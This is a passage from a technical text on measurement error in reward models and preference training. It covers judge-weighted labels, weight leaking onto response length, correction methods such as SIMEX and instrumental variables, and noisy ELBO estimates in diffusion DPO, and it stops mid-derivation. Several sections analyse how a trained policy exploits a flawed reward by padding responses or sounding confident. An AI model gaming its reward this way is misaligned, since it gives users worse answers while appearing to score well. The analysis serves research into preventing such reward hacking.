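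Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions covering 29 biases, with simulated labels that favored the biased answer three to one. A 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% of the time after training with any fixed $\alpha$, and 67.6% of the time after training with the judge's values of $\alpha$.

The extra information here is the judge's opinion of the answer. The method works because two annotators who disagree about the same pair get different values of $\alpha$, which amounts to discarding the labels the judge thinks are wrong. This is different from estimating a pair's sensitivity, because low sensitivity pulls votes towards 50–50 and can't produce a three-to-one majority for the wrong answer, which requires a default. On a smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues also tried scoring only the question, so that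 both choices got the same $\alpha$. The model was then right 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed value, compared with 54.6% when the judge scored only the chosen answer.

The gain therefore depends on the judge recognizing the bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, training with its values beat the fixed-$\alpha$ baseline by more than 80 percentage points. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The paper also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically backwards and reverse its scores on them. A judge that misses the same hidden flaws as the annotators would leave the affected labels at full weight.

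## Noisy inputs to the reward model

Even if annotators notice every flaw, the reward model may not receive the information they used. An annotator might open each cited source, while the reward model gets only an automated factuality score. A pipeline might summarize a long report before scoring it, or guess what a user wants from a few messages. The labels then reflect true quality, but the reward model's inputs measure it with noise. This noise shrinks the weight on the badly measured input and shifts part of that weight to correlated inputs.

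### Where the lost weight goes

Let $Q$ be a response's quality and $L$ its length, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. Annotators care only about quality, so the true weights are 1 and 0. The model receives the exact length, but in place of quality it receives $W = Q + U$, where $U$ is classical error with variance $v$. Least squares picks weights $a$ and $b$ so that the prediction $aW + bL$ has the same covariance with each input as the true reward does:

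$$(1+v)\,a + \rho\, b = 1, \qquad \rho\, a + b = \rho.$$

The second equation gives $b = \rho(1-a)$, and substituting this into the first gives

$$a = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+v}, \qquad b = \frac{\rho\, v}{1-\rho^2+v}.$$

For a correlation of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the weights are $0.75/1.75 = 0.43$ for quality and $0.5/1.75 = 0.29$ for length. The reward model therefore rewards length, although the annotators did not. Including length also lowers the weight on quality, which would be 0.5 if the noisy score were the only input. Length accounts for a quarter of the variance in quality, which leaves less for the score to explain, while the noise in the score stays the same.

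| Correlation | Noise variance | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Quality that one unit of length can replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 2.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.29 | −0.67 |

The leaked weight on length has the same sign as the correlation between length and quality, so if better responses tend to be shorter, the model penalizes length. If annotators do care about length, the model's weight on length is the sum of the true weight and the leaked one.

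Preference learning compares responses to the same prompt, so the relevant variances and correlation are those within a prompt. Answers to the same question usually differ less in quality than answers to different questions, but the tool's noise may be just as large. A reliability ratio computed over a whole dataset can therefore be too high for these comparisons.

The formulas are exact for least squares and approximate for a Bradley–Terry fit. If all the variables are normally distributed and the two responses are independent, the logistic curve multiplies both weights by a further factor of about 0.86, reducing them to 0.37 and 0.25. Their ratio stays the same in this case but may change with other distributions. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) treats the reliability ratio as only a first-order correction for log-odds and warns that noise can also distort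 the shape of a nonlinear relationship.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model in this situation. A hidden variable, user engagement, makes responses both better and longer, but preferences depend only on quality. The model receives a noisy quality score and the exact length. It gives length a positive weight, so padding a response raises its reward. The paper's remedy removes the part of both the score and the preference that length predicts. This brings the length weight near zero, so padding has little effect on the reward. In a linear model, however, the remedy leaves the weight on quality at 0.43 in the example above, so it does not correct for the noise.

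### What the policy learns to do

With weights of 0.43 on quality and 0.29 on length, a rewrite that adds one standard deviation of length and loses half a standard deviation of quality still gains 0.07 in reward on average. Because the pipeline measures quality badly, optimization shifts effort from quality to correlated features that the pipeline measures well, such as length.

A KL penalty limits this shift but does not remove it. Suppose quality and length are normally distributed under the starting policy, and the tool's noise is drawn anew for each response, so it averages out during training. Reweighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$ then moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the correct reward would raise average quality by 1 and average length by 0.5, because better responses tended to be longer under the starting policy.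 The fitted reward raises quality by only $0.43 + 0.5 \times 0.29 = 0.57$, and length still rises by 0.5. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.57 restores the full gain in quality but raises length by 0.88.

Removing length from the inputs may increase the weight on other irrelevant features. Suppose formatting also has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and with length, and annotators care about neither length nor formatting. The fitted weights are 0.40 for quality and 0.20 each for length and formatting. Without length, the weight on formatting rises to 0.29. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that, in practice, reducing one bias redirects optimization towards others. It also cites experiments in which two methods for reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

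The leak can also be larger than the length weight suggests. Suppose the quality score comes from an AI judge that gives half a point of undeserved credit for each unit of length. The fit partly compensates by lowering the separate length weight from 0.29 to 0.07. But padding also raises the judge's score, so one unit of padding still adds 0.29 to the total reward. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026), which proves a shrinkage result for noisy AI-generated inputs, warns that other kinds of error can cause bias beyond simple shrinkage. To measure the leak, a developer should pad some responses and rescore them instead of relying on the length weight.

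A real reward model may have a length bias because its inputs are noisy or because annotators like long responses. Averaging several independent quality scores and refitting helps to distinguish the two causes. Averaging four scores cuts $v$ from 1 to 0.25, which lowers the leaked weight from 0.29 to 0.13, but a real preference for length would remain.

### Neural networks

Most reward models are neural networks, so it matters whether a flexible model can avoid the problem. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) examines why models that estimate the properties of stars predict too narrow a range. Ting simulated linear regressions with evenly spread inputs and perfect labels, and the predictions were still compressed, so the compression does not require the inaccurate labels or lack of extreme examples that astronomers often blamed. Ting argued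 that neural networks would behave the same way but did not train any in that paper.

In the follow-up described earlier, Ting's network compressed its predictions as much as linear regression did. With noise about three times as large as the signal, the predictions covered only about a tenth of the true range. The inputs were again evenly spread, and changing the amount of noise in the labels had little effect. Adding new random noise to the inputs on every training pass, a common way to make networks more robust, does not remove the bias either, because the network still learns from inputs centered on the noisy measurements.

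More measurements of the same underlying quantity help. In a test with several correlated inputs, each with its own independent noise, the network closely followed a formula. At the highest noise level, that formula gives 0.22 of the true range for three inputs and 0.74 for thirty. A reward model that receives scores from many judges could benefit in the same way, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

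Neural networks also shift weight between related inputs when one of them is noisy. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used a network to estimate how an image affects an outcome while controlling for a second, related variable. The bias in the image's estimated effect fell as the sample grew when the network received the exact second variable, but leveled off when it received a noisy version.

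A reward model that reads the full response has exact inputs in one sense, because the text contains no measurement error. But if the model cannot check the facts, it can judge accuracy only from indirect signs, which may include length.

### Decisions based on noisy inputs

Biased weights lead to bad decisions if a system acts on them. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) studies this problem in contextual bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly observes a situation, picks an action and sees the reward for that action only. For example, a health app might use a prediction of the user's stress to decide whether to send a suggestion.

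For any number of inputs, if $\theta$ is the vector of true weights, least squares settles at

$$(\Sigma_x + \Sigma_e)^{-1}\,\Sigma_x\,\theta,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the true inputs and $\Sigma_e$ that of the errors. The two-feature result above is a special case. Weight can also leak between uncorrelated inputs if their *errors* are correlated, which could happen when one judge scores several qualities in a single pass.

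In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm chooses between two actions. The reward for the first is the value of the first feature, and the reward for the second is the negative of that value. The second feature is irrelevant. The noise adds the same amount to both features but never changes the sign of the first, so anyone who knew the true weights would always choose correctly. For the first action, the true weights are 1 and 0, but the formula gives 0.69 and −0.31. An algorithm that used these weights would pick the wrong action a quarter of the time. Guo and colleagues ran two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, 100 times each for 10,000 rounds. The total loss kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, so the algorithms did not correct the mistake with experience.

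The textbook correction subtracts $\Sigma_e$ from the covariance matrix of the noisy inputs. It fails here because the algorithm uses those inputs to choose actions. Errors that make an action look good are overrepresented in the rounds where the algorithm chose that action, so the errors in those rounds no longer have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_e$. In a second example, where the true weight is −1, the textbook correction gives −1.17 under one simple policy and other values under other policies. Guo and colleagues fix this by weighting each round by the inverse of the probability of the chosen action given the noisy inputs. This requires the algorithm to keep trying every action some of the time.

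The table gives the average loss per round, compared with a policy that knows the true situation. The first two rows come from a synthetic environment with 50,000 rounds, and the others come from a 2,500-round simulation based on HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking.

| Environment | Input noise variance | Reward noise variance | Thompson sampling | UCB | Textbook correction | New correction |
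|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Synthetic | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.392 | 0.205 |
| HeartSteps | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| HeartSteps | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.321 | 0.918 | 1.322 | 1.458 |

The synthetic result probably exaggerates the need for a correction, because the inputs averaged 1 instead of 0 and the uncorrected algorithms had no constant term. The inputs and errors came from fixed normal distributions, so ordinary regression with a constant term would have learned the best possible prediction from the noisy inputs. In the long run, it would have done at least as well as the corrected algorithm.

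The HeartSteps simulation is closer to policy training because the algorithm's choices affect its later inputs. Each suggestion adds to the user's burden, which is the noisy input. When rewards had little noise, both corrections cut the loss by more than two thirds at the two higher levels of input noise, but by less than a quarter at the lowest. At a reward noise of 5.0, the level in the original study, the new correction did worse than UCB at two of the three levels of input noise. Removing the bias increased the variance of the estimates, and 2,500 rounds were too few to offset this.

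### Inferring a hidden situation

An assistant may have to infer a user's goal from their messages, using an imperfect model of how users behave. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* analyzes a learner that assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and updates it after every observation. The learner then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the features it expects given those probabilities.

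The paper proves that the error in the reward weights is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + \sqrt{\zeta},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\epsilon$ is the average error in the inferred probabilities, and $\zeta$ is the strength of a regularization term. With the recommended $\zeta$, which is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, the last two terms are of the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Four times as many comparisons would halve the first term, but halving the other two requires inferred probabilities that are four times as accurate.

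The paper's simulation had 20 hidden states, five reward features and sequences of ten steps. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000 and the error in the inferred probabilities from 0.05 to 0.30, and ran 100 trials of each combination. For a given number of comparisons, the error in the reward weights was generally larger when the probabilities were less accurate.

For classical noise in a linear model, the two-feature derivation proves that some error remains no matter how many comparisons the learner collects, because the formulas for $a$ and $b$ do not depend on sample size. The theorem does not prove this, because it sets only an upper limit.

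### When a good predictor is enough

The weights of 0.43 and 0.29 could be defended as correct, because they best predict quality from a noisy score and an exact length. A model that will receive equally noisy inputs later should use them. Likewise, the flattened line in the example of the students' ages was the right one for guessing an age from an equally unreliable record. According to *Beyond Second-Order Information* (2026), work on logistic regression with noisy inputs mostly has a different goal, which is to recover the relationship with the clean inputs.

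The objection is correct when a developer uses the reward model to choose among ordinary responses. Suppose the starting policy writes 16 responses, the pipeline scores each one once, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. With the fitted weights, the chosen response is on average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. With the true weights of 1 and 0 applied to the same noisy scores, the average is 1.25. The fitted weights do better because length is useful evidence of quality here, and "correcting" the model would discard that evidence.

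Training a policy can invalidate the argument even if the policy never learns to pad. Many similar responses are scored during training, so fresh noise averages out and the policy in effect responds to a much more accurate measure of quality than the one used to fit the weights. In the earlier example with normally distributed features, if $\beta$ is set so that the fitted and true weights move the policy the same KL divergence from its starting point, the fitted weights produce 92% of the quality gain and 1.6 times the length increase that the true weights produce.

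Padding does more damage. Long responses in the training data were better on average, perhaps because their writers had more to say. Once the policy learns to add length without content, length stops being evidence of quality, but the reward model still adds 0.29 for each unit of length. Refitting the model on the new responses would lower that weight, but this would help only until the policy learned to exploit another correlate of quality.

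The true weights of 1 and 0 describe what annotators reward, so they stay correct when the policy changes how length relates to quality. Regression calibration, SIMEX, instrumental variables and networks that estimate the true inputs are methods for recovering these weights.

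## Correcting noisy inputs with regression calibration, SIMEX and instruments

A developer who wants to recover the true weights of a reward can use regression calibration, SIMEX or instrumental variables. Suppose each response has a true accuracy $X$ with variance 1, and its quality $Y$ rises by 1 for each unit of accuracy, with unrelated scatter of variance 1. A tool measures accuracy as $W = X + U$, where $U$ is classical error with variance $v = 1$. The reliability ratio $\lambda$ is 0.5, so least squares regression of $Y$ on $W$ gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 1.

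All of these methods need information about the error beyond the noisy scores. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, distinguish a validation subset, where the true values are known, from a calibration subset, where the better measurements still contain random error. Scoring the same responses twice can also work if the two errors are independent.

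### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each noisy score with the expected true value and then fits the usual model.

1. Score a random subset of the responses twice.
2. Take half the variance of the differences between the two scores. This estimates the noise variance. In the example the differences have variance 2, so $v = 1$.
3. Subtract $v$ from the variance of the scores and divide by that variance. The scores have variance 2, so $\lambda = (2-1)/2 = 0.5$.
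4. Shrink every score towards the average by the factor $\lambda$. A response that scores 2 points above average gets a value 1 point above average.
5. Refit the model with the new values. They are half as spread out as the old ones, so the slope doubles from 0.5 to 1.
6. Draw new samples of responses with replacement, repeat steps 2 to 5 on each, and use the spread of the resulting slopes as the standard error. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

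With a validation subset, we can regress the true values on the scores instead of doing steps 2 and 3. Both versions assume that the tool's error doesn't help predict quality once we know the true accuracy.

Step 6 matters because $\lambda$ is an estimate. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 responses and the tool scored 100 of them twice. Treating $\lambda$ as known would give a standard error of about 0.055 for the corrected slope. Including the uncertainty about $\lambda$ raises it to about 0.16.

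In a linear model the correction is exact. Averaging $Y = a + bX + \eta$ over all responses with the same score gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W] = a + b\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid W],$$

so a regression on the expected true value has slope $b$. The true values still scatter around their expected value, but this is Berkson error, which does not bias a straight line.

A Bradley–Terry model passes the scatter through a logistic curve, which flattens the fit. In the example, accuracy still has a variance of 0.5 once we know the score, so the difference in accuracy between two responses still has a variance of 1. If the true weight is 1, meaning the annotators' log-odds rise by 1 per unit of accuracy, the approximation used earlier for noisy reward differences gives a calibrated weight of $1/\sqrt{1+\pi/8} = 0.85$, compared with 0.42 without calibration. If the true weight is 3, the calibrated fit gives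 1.4. The developer can offset this leftover shrinkage by lowering $\beta$ when it is the same for every input.

If the reward model also has exact inputs, step 4 has to use them. In the earlier example with a noisy quality score and an exact length, the fitted weights were 0.43 and 0.29 instead of the correct 1 and 0. Halving the quality score changes them to 0.86 and 0.29, so length still gets weight it should not have. Replacing the score with the expected quality given both the score and the length gives the correct weights.

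Regression calibration changes the weight but not the predictions. For a response that scores 2 points above average, the uncorrected model predicts a quality of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ above average. Calibration shrinks the score from 2 to 1, so the calibrated model predicts $1 \times 1 = 1$. The correction matters only when the developer applies the weight of 1 to something more accurate than a single noisy score. As described earlier, policy training is such a case if the noise is fresh. The developer should then fit the weights on calibrated scores but apply them to raw scores during training, because calibrating those scores too would bring back the factor of 0.5.

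### SIMEX

Cook and Stefanski introduced SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, in 1994. The analyst adds more noise to the data, measures how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to what it would have been without noise.

1. Estimate the noise variance $v$, as in regression calibration.
2. Add random noise of variance $0.5v$ to every score and refit the model. Repeat this many times and average the slopes.
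3. Do the same with added noise of variance $v$, $1.5v$ and $2v$.
4. Fit a curve to the average slopes as a function of $s$, the added noise as a multiple of $v$.
5. Extend the curve to $s = -1$, where the total noise, $(1+s)v$, is zero.
6. Bootstrap the whole procedure to get a standard error.

In the example the slope is $1/(2+s)$, so it falls as follows.

| Added noise ($s$) | Total noise variance | Fitted slope |
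|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The answer depends heavily on the curve. At $s=-1$, a straight line through these five slopes gives 0.60, a quadratic gives 0.75, and a curve of the form $c/(d+s)$ gives the correct value of 1. The quadratic passes within 0.005 of every point in the table, so a good fit to the simulated slopes is no evidence that the extrapolation is right. We know the correct form here only because the model is linear with one noisy input. The problem is much smaller when there is less noise, and with a reliability of 0.9 the quadratic gives 0.995.

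SIMEX requires no assumption about how the true values are distributed, and it works with any model that can be refitted. The error must be classical, though, or the noise SIMEX adds will not resemble the noise already in the data.

### Using one measurement to instrument another

An instrumental variable is related to the true quantity but not to the error in its measurement. A second noisy measurement qualifies if its error is independent of the error in the first.

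1. Score every response twice, giving $W_1$ and $W_2$.
2. Regress $W_1$ on $W_2$ and keep the predicted values.
3. Regress quality on the predicted values.
4. Swap the roles of the two scores, repeat, and combine the estimates.

Economists call steps 2 and 3 two-stage least squares. The resulting slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(W_2, Y)}{\mathrm{cov}(W_2, W_1)} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(X)}{\mathrm{var}(X)} = 1.$$

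Unlike the variance of $W_1$, the covariance of two scores with independent errors contains no noise, so the analyst never has to estimate $v$.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a version of this method that uses each measurement as an instrument for the other. They applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students, who were paid according to their answers. The results of three classic experiments they replicated changed substantially once they accounted for measurement error. They warn that noisy control variables may have led researchers to report new phenomena that are really effects of a known one that was measured badly.

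With 1,000 responses scored twice, using one score as an instrument for the other gives a standard error of about 0.063, compared with 0.027 for the uncorrected slope. The larger standard error is worth accepting to remove a bias of 0.5, but may not be when the bias is small. Dong and Millimet (2023, *Embrace the Noise*) point out that instrumental variable estimates are also biased in finite samples, and argue that it is sometimes fine to ignore measurement error.

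### When the two measurements share errors

Suppose the errors in the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$. The covariance of the scores is then $1 + \rho$, and the estimated slope is

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.25 gives a slope of 0.80. If the two scores contain identical errors, the slope is 0.5 and the method corrects nothing. Regression calibration gives the same wrong slope from the same repeats, because shared errors cancel in the differences between scores, so $v$ is underestimated. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, the errors of three frontier AI judges had a correlation of 0.56. Those were errors in right-or-wrong verdicts, but if errors in numerical scores were equally correlated, using two judges would give a slope of 0.64.

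Burtch, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *EnsembleIV*, propose a way to repair a bad instrument. Their setting is a machine-learning model made of many smaller ones, such as the trees in a random forest, whose predictions can serve as instruments for each other. The trees learn from overlapping data, so they share errors. But researchers who train such a model usually have some examples with known true values, where they can observe the errors directly. From these they compute

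$$k = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(W_2, U_1)}{\mathrm{cov}(W_1, U_1)},$$

where $U_1$ is the error in $W_1$, and use $W_2 - kW_1$ as the instrument.

Suppose the errors in our example have a correlation of 0.5. The untreated instrument gives a slope of 0.67. Here $k = 0.5$, and the new instrument $W_2 - 0.5W_1$ has a covariance of $0.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0$ with the error in $W_1$. Its covariance with both quality and $W_1$ is 0.5, so the slope is 1. But the new instrument is weaker. Its correlation with $W_1$ is 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the old one, and the standard error with 1,000 responses is about 0.09. Burtch and colleagues therefore add a step that keeps only the strongest instruments.

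The correction also depends on the trusted examples being typical. If the judges share more errors on a new policy's responses, the old value of $k$ will be too small.

### A blinded comparison

People who invent a correction usually also test it, which makes it hard to know which one to choose. Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues designed a fairer test for logistic models in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026). One team generated the data. Three other teams, each expert in particular corrections, wrote the analysis code without knowing the true relationship between the noisy variable and the outcome.

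Besides regression calibration and SIMEX, the teams tested multiple imputation and Bayesian methods. Multiple imputation resembles regression calibration but uses the outcome as well as the noisy score to guess each true value. It also draws several random guesses instead of using one average, fits the model to each set of guesses, and combines the results. The Bayesian methods specify models for the true values, the error and the outcome, and estimate all three together.

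Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) report the full results in a companion paper with the same main title. They used 1,500 simulated datasets, each with 2,000 to 30,000 people, 250 or 750 of whom had a second measurement. The noise variance was either half the true variance or equal to it. The true relationship was a straight line, a J-shape, a curve that levels off, or one of two curves that are flat up to a threshold. The teams estimated it with flexible curves such as splines, which join several polynomial pieces.

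The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for the best combination of correction and curve within each family. The last two rows show the worst combination in the study and a penalized spline fitted to exact measurements as a benchmark.

| Method | Straight line | J-shape | Leveling off | All five shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMEX, applied to points on the curve | 1.2 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
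| Bayesian | 3.5 | 34.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 |
| Regression calibration | 1.4 | 85.7 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Multiple imputation | 10.8 | 33.5 | 28.2 | 19.5 |
| Bayesian with unpenalized B-splines | 206 | 216 | 186 | 167 |
| No measurement error | 0.6 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

SIMEX performed best, although the researchers had expected it to do worst and Bayesian methods and multiple imputation to do best. Regression calibration was nearly as good as SIMEX on the linear relationship but 15 times worse on the J-shaped one. That fits the theory, since substituting an expected value ignores the Jensen gap, which is largest where the relationship bends sharply.

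Sedki and colleagues are still investigating why SIMEX performed best, and part of its advantage may be luck. For the J-shaped curve, SIMEX with natural splines had an error of 6.0, while the same splines fitted to exact measurements had an error of 14.6. A correction cannot add information that exact measurements lack, so two errors probably canceled each other out.

The effects in the study were also weak. In the straight-line case, a change of one standard deviation in the true variable moved the log-odds by only 0.13. SIMEX with a quadratic curve typically corrects too little, as in the example above, but a 25% shortfall in such a small effect adds almost nothing to the squared error. The same shortfall would add far more in preference learning, where reward differences of 1 or 2 are common.

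The final ranking also compares the corrections only with each other. Thiébaut and colleagues included uncorrected fits in the first stage, which had one dataset for each shape, but not in the larger stages. In the first stage, regression calibration and the Bayesian methods did worse on average than no correction, and the researchers suggest that added variance may partly explain this.

### Judge-scored interviews

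Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, applied SIMEX to scores from an AI judge. They wanted to know which features of an interview answer make it useful to the study it belongs to. GPT-5.4 scored 16,940 answers from 343 interviews on seven features, such as clarity and relevance to the research question, and on how much each answer contributed to the published findings. The researchers then fitted a linear model that predicts the contribution from these features and three others, including length.

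This is similar in form to a reward model that combines several judge scores. Ivey and colleagues chose the amount of added noise based on the agreement between the judge and human raters, which ranged from 0.61 for clarity to 0.87 for personal meaning on Krippendorff's alpha. After the correction, the weight on relevance to the research question rose from 0.92 to 1.32, and the weight on spontaneity (offering information that the question did not ask for) fell from 0.093 to 0.002. The number of statistically significant features dropped from seven to four. We would expect this pattern if the uncorrected model had attributed part of the effect of relevance to spontaneity.

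The corrected numbers are less certain than the pattern. Agreement with human raters is below 1 partly because the humans make mistakes, so treating all the disagreement as judge noise overcorrects. The errors also don't look independent. In 10 of the 40 worst disagreements the researchers examined, the participant had given a short reply like "mm-hmm", and the judge scored such replies lower than people did on most features. SIMEX that adds independent noise to each feature does not reproduce errors that lower several scores at once. The same model also scored both the features and the outcome. If it underrates short answers on both relevance and contribution, the apparent link between the two becomes stronger, and SIMEX then magnifies it.

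### Predictions about an AI's choices

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, used instruments to study how much people assume an AI shares their preferences. In January 2025, 300 participants made economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to wager on a gamble, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. The slope from regressing people's predictions on their own choices measures how much they project themselves onto the AI. A careless choice is a noisy measurement of what the person really prefers, so the ordinary regression slope should be too low.

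The researchers used choices in similar problems as instruments. For the 100-token gamble, the instrument was the wager in a second gamble. The correction raised the slope from 0.37 to 0.49, which implies a reliability of about 0.75 for a single choice. It also raised the slope's standard error from 0.059 to 0.094. All six corrected slopes went up, as did all six in a second experiment about predicting other people's choices.

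The second choice comes from a similar problem rather than an exact repeat, and the method assumes that it is related to the prediction only through the preference that the first choice measures. This assumption is doubtful here because people may project a general trait onto the AI. In the same experiment, participants who gave away more tokens also predicted more generosity from the AI in a problem they had never faced themselves. If general generosity affects predictions directly, the corrected slopes are too high. With several instruments for one choice, a statistical test can detect some violations, and it rejected the instruments in one of eight cases ($p = 0.01$). The gambles had only one instrument each, so the test could not be run for them.

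### Treating the true inputs as unknowns

A neural network has no slope to divide by $\lambda$. Ting proposes a correction for this case, LatentNN. It gives every training example an adjustable input $z_i$ in place of the measured input $w_i$, and it trains the network $f$ and all the $z_i$ together to minimize

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i - f(z_i))^2}{v_y} + \sum_i \frac{(w_i - z_i)^2}{v},$$

where $v_y$ is the variance of the noise in the outcome. The second sum keeps each input near its measurement. If the measurement is poor, moving an input is cheap, and the network can place it where it fits the overall relationship better. A penalty on large network weights prevents the network from memorizing individual examples.

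When the noise was as large as the signal, LatentNN's predictions covered roughly the full true range instead of half of it. It did less well with three correlated inputs, raising the share covered from 0.2 to 0.7. On simulated starlight with 10% noise, it raised that share from 0.2 to 0.5 with three measured wavelengths and to about 0.95 or more with ten or thirty. Ting recommends the method when the noise is less than about half the size of the signal, because with more noise, different random starting points give noticeably different results.

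Correcting the slope removes the compression but can make predictions for individual responses less accurate. In our running example, a model with the correct slope of 1 that receives a single noisy score predicts $W$, which has a mean squared error of 1 relative to the true accuracy. The uncorrected model predicts $0.5W$, which has a mean squared error of only 0.5.

LatentNN also needs the noise variances in advance. Ting gives a version of the loss for classification, which would suit preference labels, but reports experiments only with numerical outcomes.

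### What carries over to reward models

These experiments corrected models of health data, interviews, predictions about an AI, and stars. None fitted a reward model to preference pairs or trained a policy on the result, so they apply to preference training only by analogy. The closest demonstration is Guo and colleagues' bandit simulations, in which correcting noisy inputs usually improved decisions.

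The analogy is closest for a reward model that combines a few numerical scores, because it has weights to correct and the developer can score responses twice. The analogy is weakest for a language model that reads the response itself and outputs a reward, because there is no measured number for SIMEX to add noise to or for LatentNN to adjust.

For networks that do take noisy scores, the point-by-point version of SIMEX works around the missing coefficient by extrapolating a quantity the developer chooses, such as the change in reward when a response gets longer. This requires retraining the reward model at every noise level, and the extrapolation amplifies any randomness from training. With the five noise levels in the table above and a quadratic curve, independent errors in the five results grow by a factor of four. If retraining alone changes the quantity by 0.02, the corrected value will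 vary by 0.08.

Errors that depend on the response are a more basic problem, but they can sometimes be corrected. In the earlier example, an AI judge gave half a point of undeserved credit for each unit of length, and without a correction, one unit of padding added 0.29 to the reward. If the developer has two scores with independent random errors and includes length in the model, the instrumental variable method gives a weight of 1 to the judge's score and −0.5 to length. A unit of padding then adds 0.5 through the judge's score and subtracts 0.5 through the length term, leaving the reward unchanged.

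This works only for biases towards features that the model includes. Suppose the judge instead adds half a point per unit of confident tone, which varies independently of quality with variance 1, and the developer does not measure tone. Both scores contain this error, so the method treats it as part of true quality. The correction raises the weight on the judge's score from 0.44 to 0.80, which raises the reward for one unit of confident tone from 0.22 to 0.40. At the same $\beta$, the corrected reward pushes the policy harder towards sounding confident.

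The corrected slope is also very sensitive to the assumed noise variance. In the running example, a developer who assumes a noise variance of $v$ gets a slope of $1/(2-v)$. Assuming 0.5 gives 0.67, which is still an improvement, but assuming 1.5 gives 2. With only 20 repeated scores, the estimate of $v$ will usually lie between 0.5 and 1.7, which gives a slope between 0.66 and 3.4. With 100 repeats, the range for $v$ narrows to between 0.8 and 1.4. As with flip rates, correcting too much is more dangerous than correcting too little, so a developer with few repeats should use a value of $v$ near the bottom of the plausible range.

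## Estimated likelihoods in preference losses and importance ratios

Even with perfect labels and inputs, training can be noisy because the policy's own probabilities are uncertain. An ordinary language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens in no fixed order. The exact probability of a response depends on every order in which the model could have filled it in, and a 20-token response has more than $10^{18}$ possible orders. Developers accept this difficulty because diffusion models write several tokens at once. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites reported speedups of up to ten times over ordinary models.

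Developers replace the exact log-likelihood with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the exact value. To estimate the ELBO, they draw a masking level $t$ between 0 and 1 and mask each token with probability $t$. The model then predicts the masked tokens from the visible ones. The sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the correct tokens, divided by $t$, is one estimate. The ELBO is the average of these estimates over all masking levels and masks.

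Suppose a response has 20 tokens. At a level of 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two hidden tokens might sum to −1.2, and dividing by the level gives an estimate of −12. At 0.5, ten hidden tokens might sum to −9, which gives −18, and at 0.9, eighteen might sum to −23.4, which gives −26. If the estimates follow a smooth curve through these points, the random choice of level alone gives them a variance of about 25.

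### The Jensen gap in the DPO loss

DPO needs four of these estimates for each pair. Write $\hat B_\theta$ and $\hat B_{\text{ref}}$ for the estimated ELBOs under the policy and the reference model. The score that enters the loss is

$$\hat s = \beta\Big(\big[\hat B_\theta(y_w) - \hat B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \big[\hat B_\theta(y_l) - \hat B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

If the four errors are independent and each has a variance of 25, the score's noise variance at $\beta = 0.2$ is $v = 0.04 \times 100 = 4$. The noise has zero mean and changes with every pass over the data, because each pass draws new masks. It would average out over training if the loss were linear in the score.

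The loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$, with slope $-(1-\sigma(s))$ and curvature $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. By the second-order approximation used earlier for the Jensen gap,

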